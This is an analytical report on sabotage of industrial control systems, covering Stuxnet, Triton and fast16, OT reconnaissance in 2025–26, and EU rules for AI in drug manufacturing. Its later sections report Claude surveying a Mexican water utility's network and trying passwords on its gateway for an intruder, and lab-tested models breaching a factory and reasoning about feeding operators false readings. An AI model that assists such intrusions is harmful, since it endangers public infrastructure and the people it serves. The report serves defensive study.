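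The accuracy a simulator needs depends on what it is used to predict. Even the crude bath model correctly shows water rising when more flows in than out, and general lessons like this carry over from the public simulators to most plants. To predict that a disturbance will shut down a particular plant, a simulator needs roughly correct responses and that plant's actual shutdown limits. Predicting a specific kind of damage requires much greater accuracy because, as with an imitated controller, the error has to be smaller than the margin. The simulator also has to get the timing of the process, the operators and the safety equipment right, since damage that would take ten minutes doesn't happen if the shutdown acts after five. The plant's condition on the day matters too, and at Buncefield even the staff did not fully know it.

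The Tennessee Eastman program can't predict damage, because it stops when the plant crosses a shutdown limit and doesn't calculate whether anything would break afterwards.

Real equipment can make part of a simulation more faithful. NIST's test facility connects widely used industrial controllers and network switches to a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process. The delays and quirks of these devices are real, but the chemistry is still that of a generic plant. An attacker could buy the same devices but would face the same limitation, unless they also obtained the machinery the devices control, as the makers of the Stuxnet malware reportedly did.

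## Sabotage rehearsed on duplicate equipment: Stuxnet and Triton

Stuxnet was malware that damaged equipment at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. A security company in Belarus found it in June 2010, after it had spread to computers in many countries. Natanz enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, which spin a gas very fast to separate its heavier and lighter parts. Stuxnet interfered with the controllers of some centrifuges, so that the centrifuges wore out or broke while the operators saw normal readings. Triton, found in 2017, was malware aimed at the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Neither contained any AI, but the makers of both needed detailed knowledge of particular equipment, and the safest way to get it is to practise on a duplicate.

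### The evidence for duplicate centrifuges

Stuxnet is well documented because it spread so widely that many researchers obtained samples. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, engineers at an American security company, analysed it in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). They found that it acted only on a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. They estimated that developing it took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. They also reasoned that the developers must have assembled the same controllers, with the same devices attached, to test the code. That is an inference, though a strong one, and it concerns controllers that are ordinary commercial products.

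The reports of duplicate centrifuges rest mainly on unnamed officials and experts. In *Israeli Test on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (New York Times, January 2011), Broad, Markoff and Sanger wrote that Israel had run centrifuges almost identical to Iran's at its Dimona nuclear site and had tried Stuxnet on them. Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) added that American laboratories tested the malware on centrifuges that Libya had given up in 2003, destroying some of them. Neither government has publicly confirmed any of this, but SecurityWeek, like many publications now, attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel without giving a source.

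The story is technically plausible. Iran and Libya had both bought the same centrifuge design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, so machines of the right type existed outside Iran. By testing them, the attackers could learn how much mistreatment such a machine withstands, which they probably couldn't learn from documents. Few attackers have this opportunity, because most chemical plants have no duplicate that another government has handed over.

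The attackers could not have learned everything they needed from the duplicates. According to Sanger, the operation began with a program that mapped the control system at Natanz and sent the information back, because the test machines could not show how Iran had connected its own. His sources also blamed a programming error for Stuxnet's escape from the plant, which led to its discovery. Tests on centrifuges would not have revealed that error, because it affected how the program spread between ordinary computers.

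Estimates of the damage vary. In November 2010, Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted to problems with a limited number of centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond, in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), used international inspectors' reports to argue that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010, possibly because of Stuxnet. The New York Times put the loss at about a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. Both figures could be right, because Natanz was running fewer than 5,000 of its nearly 9,000 installed machines at the time. However, Iran's centrifuges also broke often without sabotage, and the inspectors' counts don't separate the two causes.

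The effect on Iran's nuclear programme is even less certain. Officials in the Obama administration told Sanger that the attacks had delayed it by 18 months to two years. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Barzashka calls the evidence for such an effect circumstantial and points out that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during that period. The officials had a reason to overstate the result, as Iran did to understate it. If the reports of testing are true, an attack backed by two governments and rehearsed on the actual type of machine may have done no more than delay the programme.

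### Triton and the safety controllers

The plant that Triton struck is widely identified as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea. American documents don't name it, but Hart Energy reports that the British government placed the refinery in Saudi Arabia. Its safety instrumented system used Triconex controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric, to shut the process down in an emergency.

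The attackers wrote the first version of Triton's code in June 2016, about a year before they used it, and would have started the research behind it months earlier. That estimate comes from Marina Krotofil, one of the researchers behind the vinyl acetate study and by then an analyst at the security company FireEye, who is quoted in McMillan's *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers designed Triton for one controller model and a small range of versions of its firmware, the software built into the device.

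A year of preparation apparently hadn't supplied everything the attackers needed, so they continued to study the product inside the plant. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports American prosecutors' allegations that they entered the company's office network in May 2017, gathered technical logs on the safety controllers, read past data in the plant's historian and worked out how an engineering workstation communicated with the controllers. This resembles the discovery stage that Krotofil and colleagues had described two years earlier.

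The attackers learned on site that the controllers accepted new code only when a physical key was in the "program" position. Staff had left some of the keys in that position, which the attackers could not have learned from a duplicate. As with the missing padlock at Buncefield, a small lapse removed a protection that would have cost nothing to use.

### Two failed attempts

The attackers installed Triton in June 2017, and the refinery went into an emergency shutdown within minutes. Several weeks later, they returned with a version tailored to the controllers' model. According to Dark Reading, this version copied itself to other Triconex controllers within hours, but a safety feature detected a problem and shut the refinery down again.

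E&E News reports that the engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant when part of the complex went offline in August. They saw nothing unusual because the fault was in the safety system. The FBI attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware, which the controllers detected as an anomaly. The *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) says more specifically that a check of the controllers' code failed. In CircleID (2017), FireEye's investigators describe the controllers as having entered a "failed safe state". Engineers design safety controllers to stop the process if they can't confirm that their own program is sound. Similarly, a leak in a train's air line applies the brakes.

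A flawed attack on such a system will therefore tend to shut the plant down, which costs money but is what the system is designed to do. Even a flawless attack would not have caused an accident by itself. The FBI says the attackers could have caused serious damage and loss of life if the plant had then entered an unsafe state, so they would still have needed to trigger such a state. But with the failure rates assumed for the water tank, disabling the shutdown would raise the chance that an attacker's trigger succeeds from one in a thousand to one in ten.

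It is not settled whether the attackers wanted an accident. FireEye's Mandiant division, which investigated, judged "with moderate confidence" that they were developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by mistake, according to The Washington Times (2018). Unnamed officials and experts told the New York Times that the aim was an explosion, MIT Technology Review reported. The evidence fits Mandiant's more cautious version, because the attackers rewrote Triton after it had already stopped the refinery once, which they would not have needed to do if they only wanted to stop it.

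### What a rehearsal can miss

No public evidence shows that Triton's makers had a duplicate controller, but they spent more than a year on the project and could easily have afforded one. Dark Reading's *Researchers Release Free TRITON/TRISIS Malware Detection Tools* reports that a team at the security company Nozomi Networks re-created the attack in its laboratory. The team found the controller hardware on sale online for $5,000 to $10,000 and a copy of the engineering software for about $3.

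If the attackers did rehearse, they either tested too little or used equipment that differed from the refinery's. The second version of Triton suggests that the equipment differed, because tailoring it to the refinery's model makes sense only if the first version didn't fit. The tailored version failed too, so some of the mismatch probably remained.

More testing might not have helped. If a program had a one-in-twenty chance of causing a fault on each controller it entered, ten trials on a duplicate would show no fault about 60 per cent of the time. In a real plant with six such controllers, the chance of a fault on at least one would be about 26 per cent. And if the fault came from something the duplicate lacked, such as different firmware or a program written for the real plant, no number of trials would reveal it.

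Each attempt on the real refinery therefore served as a test, and the attackers could not hide the result. The first shutdown could have ended the operation, but the company's response evidently didn't remove the attackers, who installed Triton again weeks later. The investigation after the August shutdown found the intruders and the malware. Plant owners have good reason to treat an unexplained safety shutdown as a possible attack, because it may be the only visible sign of one.

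The attackers then broke into a file server to find out how the refinery had responded, since a copy of the equipment could not tell them about its people and procedures. Between February and July 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, they researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. FireEye found the same group at a second industrial facility, with new tools. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, says that the group had reportedly been in the networks there for almost a year before it reached the safety workstation, so having studied one plant didn't make the next one quick.

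Schneider Electric fixed the weakness in a new version of the controller in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions remained in use and that someone could design a similar attack on other makes. The FBI recommended isolated networks for safety systems, regular checks on the physical keys and an alarm whenever a key is in the "program" position. Defenders can also use copies of a controller, and Nozomi's researchers released a simulated Triconex that a plant can install as a decoy to expose intruders who study it.

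### Who was charged and sanctioned

The American government blames Triton on the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM), a Russian state institute in Moscow. The Treasury sanctioned the institute in October 2020 over its connection to the malware, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Sanctions Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware That Targets Industrial Systems* (2020).

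In June 2021, a grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, on three counts, including conspiracy to damage an energy facility. The Department of Justice made the charges public in March 2022. A week later, the Treasury sanctioned Gladkikh along with the institute's director, Sergei Bobkov, and a deputy director, Konstantin Malevanyy (U.S. Treasury Department, *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War*, 2022). Gladkikh's department publicly described its research on threats to infrastructure as defensive, which may have been partly true, since defenders and attackers study the same equipment.

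No court has tested the allegations about Gladkikh's own actions, which include most of the detail on how the attackers studied the controllers. The evidence for the malware and the shutdowns is firmer because the investigators who worked at the plant described both in 2017, years before the charges.

### fast16 and the corrupted simulation

Stuxnet's makers reportedly prepared their attack using copies of the real machines. An older piece of malware altered the results of engineering simulations, which are copies in software, while they ran. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), from the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes this program, whose core parts date from 2005. Somebody uploaded one of its main components to a public malware database nearly ten years before the report, but almost no antivirus product recognises it even now.

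Engineers simulate events that are too dangerous or expensive to stage, such as car crashes, building collapses and explosions, and they rely on the results because they can't easily check them against reality. SentinelLABS found three simulation suites that the fast16 malware might have targeted but could not determine which. Symantec's *Fast16* then confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA, which was one of those three, and AUTODYN. It concluded that the malware interfered only with full-scale simulations of high-explosive detonations, leaving the results of ordinary work correct, and that its purpose was almost certainly to sabotage nuclear weapons research.

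A check for this kind of tampering has to repeat the real calculation on a computer that doesn't share the first one's network. Because fast16 spread through the site's network, another computer there would probably produce the same wrong answer. Suppose somebody tampers with every calculator in an office so that totals above 1,000 come out 10 per cent too low. Checking that 2 + 2 makes 4 would find nothing, and neither would repeating the real sum on a colleague's calculator. A calculator from another building would expose the error, as would pencil and paper.

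Nobody knows whether fast16 worked. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that engineers received distorted results with no sign that anything was wrong. Symantec is less sure, because its analysis found that the malware could cut some outputs to a tenth of their true value or less, and an expert might have noticed that these no longer agreed with the rest of the simulation. Symantec also found that the attackers seem to have added instructions for a newer version of one program first and for an older version later. Perhaps the users distrusted their results and went back to the older software, and the attackers followed them. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal, and the inference depends on the order in which the attackers added their instructions.

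The origin of fast16 is also inferred. *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026) calls it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American, and says it was used against Iran. The main clues are that the name appears in a leaked list that American intelligence operators used to recognise friendly or other governments' malware, and that published studies link Iran's weapons research to LS-DYNA. Both clues fit Schneier's account but don't prove it, and neither technical report identifies a victim. How long fast16 preceded Stuxnet depends on how one counts. SentinelLABS puts it at least five years before Stuxnet, apparently counting to Stuxnet's discovery, while Symantec puts it about two years before Stuxnet became active.

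If somebody altered the simulator used to train an AI controller, the controller would learn a wrong rule and then pass every test that engineers ran on the same simulator. The engineers at Yokkaichi might have caught this, because they also checked their model against the real tower. But those checks covered mostly ordinary conditions, so they could have missed an error that appeared only in rare ones. The error fast16 introduced was similarly confined to one type of simulation.

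### Cost, time and skill

The published evidence allows only a rough comparison of what the three operations required:

| | Stuxnet | Triton | fast16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the makers had to understand | Centrifuges, their controllers and the layout of one plant | One model of safety controller and how one refinery used it | Up to ten versions of simulation software and what the users did with it |
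| Cost of a copy to practise on | Low for the controllers; the centrifuges were hardly obtainable except by governments | $5,000–10,000 for the hardware | The price of commercial software, for each version |
| Evidence that they practised on one | Unnamed officials and experts | None published | None published |
| Time | About six months of core development, by estimate | About a year from the first code to the first attempt | Years of keeping up with software updates |
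| Scarcest skill | Enrichment engineering | The inner workings of one safety product | The physics of explosions |
| Known result | Up to about 1,000 centrifuges lost | Two emergency shutdowns | Unknown |

Most of the cost of these operations was probably the time of people who understood the equipment, rather than the price of the copy. Triton's makers could have bought a controller for less than the price of a used car, but they still spent more than a year on the work and failed twice. Symantec considers the knowledge behind fast16 unusual for any era and very unusual for 2005. Help Net Security concludes that a lack of process knowledge, rather than a lack of access to machines, has kept this type of attack rare.

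A copy can also become outdated. The makers of fast16 apparently had to prepare for each new version of the software their targets used, and Triton worked only with certain firmware versions. A routine update can therefore undo months of an attacker's preparation, although industrial sites often keep older versions in use for many years.

If a plant used an AI controller, an attacker with stolen model files could practise on exactly the software the plant runs, at almost no expense and without the differences that may have defeated Triton. But the files would not reproduce physical equipment such as a distillation tower, and the reported destruction of centrifuges in American laboratories suggests that even governments did not trust calculations to predict how real machines break.

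## Reconnaissance of control systems in 2025 and 2026

An attack on an industrial company usually begins in the office network. To do damage through the controls, the intruder has to get into OT, study the process and make a harmful change. Triton's makers reached the last step but failed at it. Few intruders get that far, but since 2025 security companies and government agencies have reported more of them studying how processes work, and intruders have begun to use language models for part of the work.

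### Where most attempts stop

*A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026), by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the Russian company's industrial security team, lists 163 incidents that victims publicly confirmed that quarter. It describes five as attacks on control systems, some of which took place in 2025.

Many attackers don't need to reach the controls, because an extortionist can stop a factory by encrypting company systems without knowing anything about its process. West Pharmaceutical Services, an American company that makes packaging for injectable drugs, had to restart manufacturing site by site after attackers encrypted some of its systems in May. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, the analyst Paddy Harrington says that organised criminals want money and usually have little interest in causing physical harm.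 The same article reports that Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells industrial security products, counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025.

Attackers can reach a plant's equipment without going through the office network if the equipment is connected directly to the internet. The cases below include both routes. The food producer's case comes from Help Net Security, and the others come from Kaspersky ICS CERT's overview.

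| Target | What the attackers reached | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mackay Sugar, Australia | Part of the company's IT | Milling stopped, and all three mills were running again about two weeks later |
| Water plant in Minot, North Dakota | A server of the control system | Staff worked by hand for about 16 hours, and the water stayed safe |
| Thermal power plant in Sweden | Systems that control equipment, at least as the target | The plant's built-in protection defeated the attack |
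| Fuel tank gauges at American petrol stations | The readings that operators see | False fuel levels, but no physical damage |
| Waterworks in five Polish towns | Equipment settings, in some cases | A direct risk to the water supply |
| Food producer in Israel | Refrigeration valves | Destroyed compressors and most of a week of repairs |

At Minot, the attackers put ransomware on a control server and left a message that did not directly ask for money. Manual operation went well for 16 hours, though few practitioners in the SANS survey thought their plants could run manually for more than 48 hours.

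The petrol stations' gauges were connected to the internet without a password. CISA, the FBI, the NSA and the Department of Energy warned in June that hackers were targeting such gauges in several industries. The false fuel level did no damage, but the Buncefield tank overflowed after its gauge stuck and kept showing an old level.

### Mapping control loops

Dragos, an American OT security company, reports that several groups now study whole control loops. *Launched*, which introduces the company's 2026 annual report, reports that a group Dragos calls KAMACITE surveyed industrial devices in the United States between March and July 2025. The group targeted operator panels, motor drives, meters and remote gateways together. Someone who finds all of these at one site can start to work out what the operators see, what they can change and how the plant measures the result.

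A second group, VOLTZITE, got further. Dragos says in a press release on Business Wire that VOLTZITE manipulated the software on engineering workstations to take configuration files and alarm data, and investigated which operating conditions would trigger a shutdown. Dragos therefore moved the group to the second stage of the ICS Cyber Kill Chain, a standard description of industrial attacks in which the first stage is the break-in and the second is preparing and delivering an attack on the controls.

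Different groups may carry out different steps. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* describes how a group called SYLVANITE breaks in and hands its access to others with expertise in control systems. KAMACITE similarly prepares the way for ELECTRUM, which Dragos holds responsible for attacks on Polish energy sites in December 2025. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* lists 30 renewable energy facilities and a large heat and power plant among the targets. The analysts needed more than three months to investigate an incident on the same day at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people.

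Dragos concludes that the groups have orders to prepare for action. In a passage quoted by TechTarget, it calls the mapping "the removal of the last practical barrier" between access and physical consequences. The evidence for the mapping is stronger than the evidence for the orders. An intruder who only wants to stay hidden also needs to know what triggers a shutdown, since a shutdown led investigators to Triton. Dragos also has a commercial interest in the finding. Its *xOT-Native Network Visibility and Security Monitoring* (2026) opens with the finding and then promotes the company's monitoring platform.

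American agencies have reported similar thefts. Help Net Security reports that CISA and its federal partners have tracked a group they believe is affiliated with Iran since at least March 2026. The group has attacked controllers in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. The controllers were on the internet and accepted connections from the manufacturer's own configuration software, so the attackers needed no software flaw. The FBI found that they had extracted project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, and had altered the data on operators' screens. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) also reports both.

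Simpler reconnaissance is far more common. Between September and November 2025, the network company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read values from industrial devices at 14,426 internet addresses. Attempts to change values came from a single machine. Security researchers also scan the internet, so some of the read requests may have been harmless.

### What the files add to a copy

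A project file can save an outsider most of the work of model extraction. In the extraction example, the outsider needed three well-chosen observations of the tank to find a, b and c, and still did not know what the controller did at 2.5 m. The project file would contain all three numbers and any special rules for high levels, including rules that had never been used.

Files from an engineering workstation, like those VOLTZITE took, could reveal more than files from an exposed controller, because Green and colleagues found that the program in a controller may lack the engineers' comments. Defenders use the same information. Dragos says in a data sheet that its platform can import project files to identify a plant's equipment, how the parts relate and how engineers have configured them.

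Alarm data can add something that a project file lacks, which is timing. Suppose a garden has a rainwater tank with a warning at 800 litres and an inlet that closes automatically at 950. Its alarm log contains these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | Level rises above 800 litres |
| 14:06 | Owner acknowledges the warning |
| 14:25 | Level reaches 950 litres and the inlet closes |

The tank gained 150 litres in 25 minutes, so

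net inflow = 150 ÷ 25 = 6 litres a minute

The settings would show the two limits, but not how long the water takes to rise from one to the other. The log also shows that the owner responded after six minutes and that the water kept rising. One afternoon is weak evidence, because the tank would fill more slowly if somebody were watering the garden. But an outsider with a log of hundreds of such events could check a simulator against the plant's behaviour in abnormal conditions, where simulators are often least accurate and ordinary operating records contain little data. A plant should therefore protect old alarm logs as carefully as its historian.

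If a plant has an AI controller, the configuration files would probably show which settings the AI can change and the limits on each. They would not normally contain the trained network, which usually runs on a separate computer. An outsider would still have to steal the network or imitate it from records, but could then test it using the plant's real limits.

### Monterrey

In the Monterrey intrusion, an AI model identified a route towards operational technology (OT) for an intruder who had not been looking for one. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the unknown intruder broke into nine Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. The security company Gambit recovered a collection of the intruder's materials and asked Dragos to examine those about the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility.

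Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these items, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and correct the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and produce structured reports in Spanish.

The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and asked Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that hosted an industrial gateway, software that passes data between OT and the office network and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Nobody had told Claude anything about industrial systems at the site, but it identified the gateway correctly, rated it an important target and looked for ways in. A single password protected the login page. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, listed likely passwords and ran an automated attempt to log in with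 them. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder got into OT.

Dragos emphasises that Claude assessed the gateway and investigated access to it on its own, while Help Net Security says the intruder instructed Claude to attack it. In both accounts, Claude recognised the gateway's importance first.

The clearest benefit to the intruder was speed. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for use inside the victims' networks, all based on publicly known techniques, and kept improving it as parts failed. A separate system for controlling infected machines went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos says, based on recovered files, that Claude identified the gateway within hours of gaining access to the office network. It estimates that a person would typically have taken considerably longer, though an intruder with industrial experience might have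 recognised the gateway just as quickly.

Dragos has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and it says current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. In its view, they make OT more visible to intruders who are already in the office network. At Monterrey, a reasonably good password stopped the intruder before they could study the process. With the right password, the intruder might have seen live readings from the water system, which could be used to build a copy, but the case does not show what Claude could have done with them.

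### Booz Allen's laboratory tests

Laboratory tests can continue past the point where the Monterrey intruder had to stop. On 6 October 2026, the American consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton published results from an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a model factory with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm, on a network divided into zones as in a working plant. The AI models achieved all eight objectives the testers set.

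The models received the network's boundaries and general directions, but no engineering documents, source code or specialist guidance. According to the Greek technology outlet Infocom, they needed a person's approval before exploiting any weakness or taking any action with a physical effect. Infocom also cites The Register's report that Booz Allen used two leading models but declined to name them.

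In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone. In another test, a model found the robotic arm, worked out its limits of movement and moved it within minutes. The models also recovered from mistakes. One changed the wrong version of an operator's display, noticed that the screens had not changed and then found the version in use. It then discovered that one gateway had open, trusted connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. The model reasoned that it could send commands to those controllers while showing operators false readings. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that this was an inference, and that the test did not show false readings deceiving a real operator.

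Firewalls, network separation and security software on individual computers delayed or blocked some of the models' actions. One controller at first refused a stop command, and in one run a motor set to local control could not be started remotely. The models often found another way, mostly by using default passwords and the devices' normal commands. Booz Allen recommends removing default passwords, separating networks more strictly, monitoring controllers for changes and keeping tested backups of their programs.

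Booz Allen calls the results preliminary. It also chose the objectives and built the environment, and its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises security services for industrial companies. Eight scenarios are also a small sample. A model with a 70 per cent chance of success in each would succeed in all eight about 6 per cent of the time. The news accounts don't report the number of failed runs or whether the 16 minutes include waiting for approval.

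The physical part of the test was also easier than attacking a chemical process. A robotic arm moves when it receives a command, and its controller stores its movement limits. A distillation tower responds slowly, several of its variables affect one another, and no single device stores all the conditions that would damage it. Infocom notes that the consequences in a real plant would depend on its equipment, layout and mechanical safeguards.

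### Plans and long sequences

The security company Frenos tested how well ten models plan attacks on water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 16,980 tests, of which 13,884 were individual decisions, 2,520 were complete plans and 576 were simulated runs. The article's headline figure applies only to the best models:

| Models | Workable plans |
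|---|---|
| Top three commercial models | 89.5–92.9% |
| Best open-weight model from outside the United States | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

A company that provides a model online can watch for misuse and close accounts, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The gap therefore gives defenders some protection while it lasts.

Frenos gave the models the information they needed and did not let them act on any real system. It acknowledges that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. A plan with a missing step may still look workable on paper. Frenos also acknowledges that the study did not show the models could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction.

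The number of steps in an attack also affects how often a model completes it. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step and cannot retry, it finishes a seven-step sequence about 48 per cent of the time and a 32-step sequence about 3 per cent of the time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built two simulated networks, one for a 32-step attack on a company's office network and one for a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

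AISI found that each tenfold increase in the computing a model uses during an attempt adds about the same amount of progress, and it saw no point at which the gains stopped. A model's failure in a test with little computing is therefore weak evidence that it would fail with more. In a real plant, an intruder can buy more computing but may not get more attempts, because each one can alert the staff.

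### Is process knowledge still scarce?

Kaspersky ICS CERT describes many recent attempts to interfere with industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy." Help Net Security builds on this, arguing that attackers tend to lack process knowledge and that AI is starting to supply it.

Two attacks on Israeli targets illustrate the first half of the argument. Whoever destroyed the food producer's compressors understood refrigeration well enough to know what would ruin them. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, had no effect because a logic error made it delete itself. The part meant to act on the equipment was also unfinished, according to the security company Darktrace. ZionSiphon therefore failed for lack of ordinary testing as well as process knowledge, and language models are already good at finding programming mistakes like its logic error.

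The Monterrey case is weaker support for the second half. Claude recognised a piece of industrial software and explained why it mattered, which helps an intruder find OT. Knowing what would damage a particular process is a different skill, and the intruder never got far enough to need it. Booz Allen's tests went further into the control system but mainly measured knowledge of networks and devices.

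How much an outsider can work out about a plant probably depends on how closely it resembles others. Refrigeration systems work in much the same way everywhere, so a person or model with general knowledge can predict a good deal about one they have never seen. Yeni Şafak mentions a French case in which hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration to spoil food and start fires. In TechTarget, the analyst Katell Thielemann worries that AI can take in publicly available technical drawings and process manuals, so that anyone determined enough could learn about control loops. That concern is reasonable for standard equipment, but a chemical plant has its own piping, tuning and history, which a model cannot learn from public manuals.

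An attacker could combine the two kinds of knowledge by giving a model stolen project files and alarm data to interpret. One of Booz Allen's models found the code it needed in a project exported from the laboratory's control software, which is some evidence that this would work. A model might also help match addresses in a program to physical equipment, a problem Green and colleagues described. Neither the Dragos nor the Kaspersky material shows an attacker using AI in this way to plan physical damage. If the method works, the secrecy of a plant's files will matter more as general engineering knowledge becomes easier to get. Kaspersky adds that industrial companies are putting OT problems into public AI models, and expects attackers to benefit eventually from the knowledge that accumulates there.

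Physical attacks may be rare for reasons besides lack of knowledge. Harrington's criminals would gain little from an explosion, and TechTarget suggests that fear of retaliation restrains governments. AI does not change either motive. It would most help people who want to cause damage but lack the skill, such as whoever wrote ZionSiphon. Help Net Security reports that attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states over six months in 2026 and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. No one has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI, so attackers can evidently do some physical harm without it.

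### AI controllers as targets

None of these cases is a documented attack on an AI process controller. At Monterrey, the intruder used AI to attack an ordinary gateway. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, describes the attack the same way. Kaspersky ICS CERT mentions no AI controller in its accounts of the five attacks on control systems.

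This is only modestly reassuring, because few plants let AI move their valves and so there have been few targets. Stealing a model and searching the copy for failures would not disturb production. If an attacker then used one of those failures, the owner might mistake the result for an ordinary AI error.

The closest parallel in Kaspersky ICS CERT's overview involves a copied radio. On 5 April 2026, a student in Taiwan stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by sending a false emergency signal that appeared to come from one of the railway's own devices. He had studied the radio system with equipment bought online, but an accomplice had to give him some of its critical settings, so observation alone was apparently not enough. The signal triggered emergency braking, which is the safe response, much as Triton's faults shut the refinery down. The railway had reportedly used the same settings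 for 19 years. If it had changed them regularly, the student's copy would soon have stopped working.

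## Drug manufacturing and the European rule on fixed models

When something goes wrong in a chemical plant, people usually notice, because a tank overflows or a safety system stops the process. Drug factories can have fires and leaks too, but their most typical failure is a defective batch that looks normal. A tablet with half the intended dose looks like any other, and pressing it doesn't push any temperature or pressure past the limits that trigger a safety instrumented system. Patients are instead protected by later checks. The manufacturer keeps a record of how it made each batch, tests samples in a laboratory and stores further samples. In the European Union, a professional called the Qualified Person must certify each batch before the company can sell it.

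These duties are part of good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards that inspectors apply to drug factories. In July 2025, European regulators proposed adding a section on AI, Annex 22, which would allow only fixed, repeatable models in the most important uses. Such models are easier to validate, meaning to show with documented tests that they do their job. They may also be easier for an outsider to copy and study.

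### Where drug makers use AI

One use is visual inspection. Cameras photograph each filled vial, and a neural network looks for cracks or stray particles and accepts or rejects the vial. Another is the soft sensor, which might estimate how moist a powder is from the light it reflects. In continuous production, ingredients enter one end of a line while tablets leave the other. A controller can use such estimates to adjust the feed as the line runs, so a wrong estimate changes the product straight away.

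According to a conference report by the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, manufacturers have used traditional machine learning for quality and process control for years, but generative AI is not yet widely used on the factory floor. BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* reports that manufacturers also use AI for office work, such as drafting procedures and helping to investigate problems. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) also records uses of AI in manufacturing. Drug makers seem to have published little as detailed as the accounts of the Yokkaichi tower, so it is hard to tell how many let a learned model adjust production by itself.

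*FDA review details use of manufacturing process models in drug applications*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reported in August 2026 that companies increasingly include mathematical models of production in their applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Such a model is also a copy of the process, and each application that relies on one probably puts some description of it in the regulator's files as well as the company's.

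### What the draft allows

PIC/S's *Annex 22* is the consultation text. PIC/S, an international association of inspection authorities, issued it together with the European Commission. The draft covers machine-learning models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or the integrity of data. It sets two conditions. The model must be static, so its parameters stay frozen during use, and it must be deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. A model can meet one condition and fail the other:

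| Model | Frozen during use? | Same output for the same input? | Critical use under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to inspect vials, then frozen | Yes | Yes | Allowed, after testing |
| The same network, retraining itself every night | No | Only until the next retraining | Should not be used |
| Language model that picks its words partly at random | Yes | No | Should not be used |

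The draft also rules out generative AI and large language models by name, though companies may use them for non-critical work if qualified staff make sure the outputs are suitable.

A frozen controller like the one at Yokkaichi could probably meet both conditions. But most of the draft's examples involve sorting things into classes, and a controller is harder to test because each of its outputs changes its next input. IFPMA (2026), the international drug industry federation, points to a separate European draft on process models, from March 2024, that would also apply to AI-driven models.

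As of 4 November 2026, Annex 22 was still a draft, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. In February, EMA (2026) expected the final document to be published by the end of the year, but EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) only commits the inspectors to giving the Commission a final text in the fourth quarter, so publication could easily slip into 2027.

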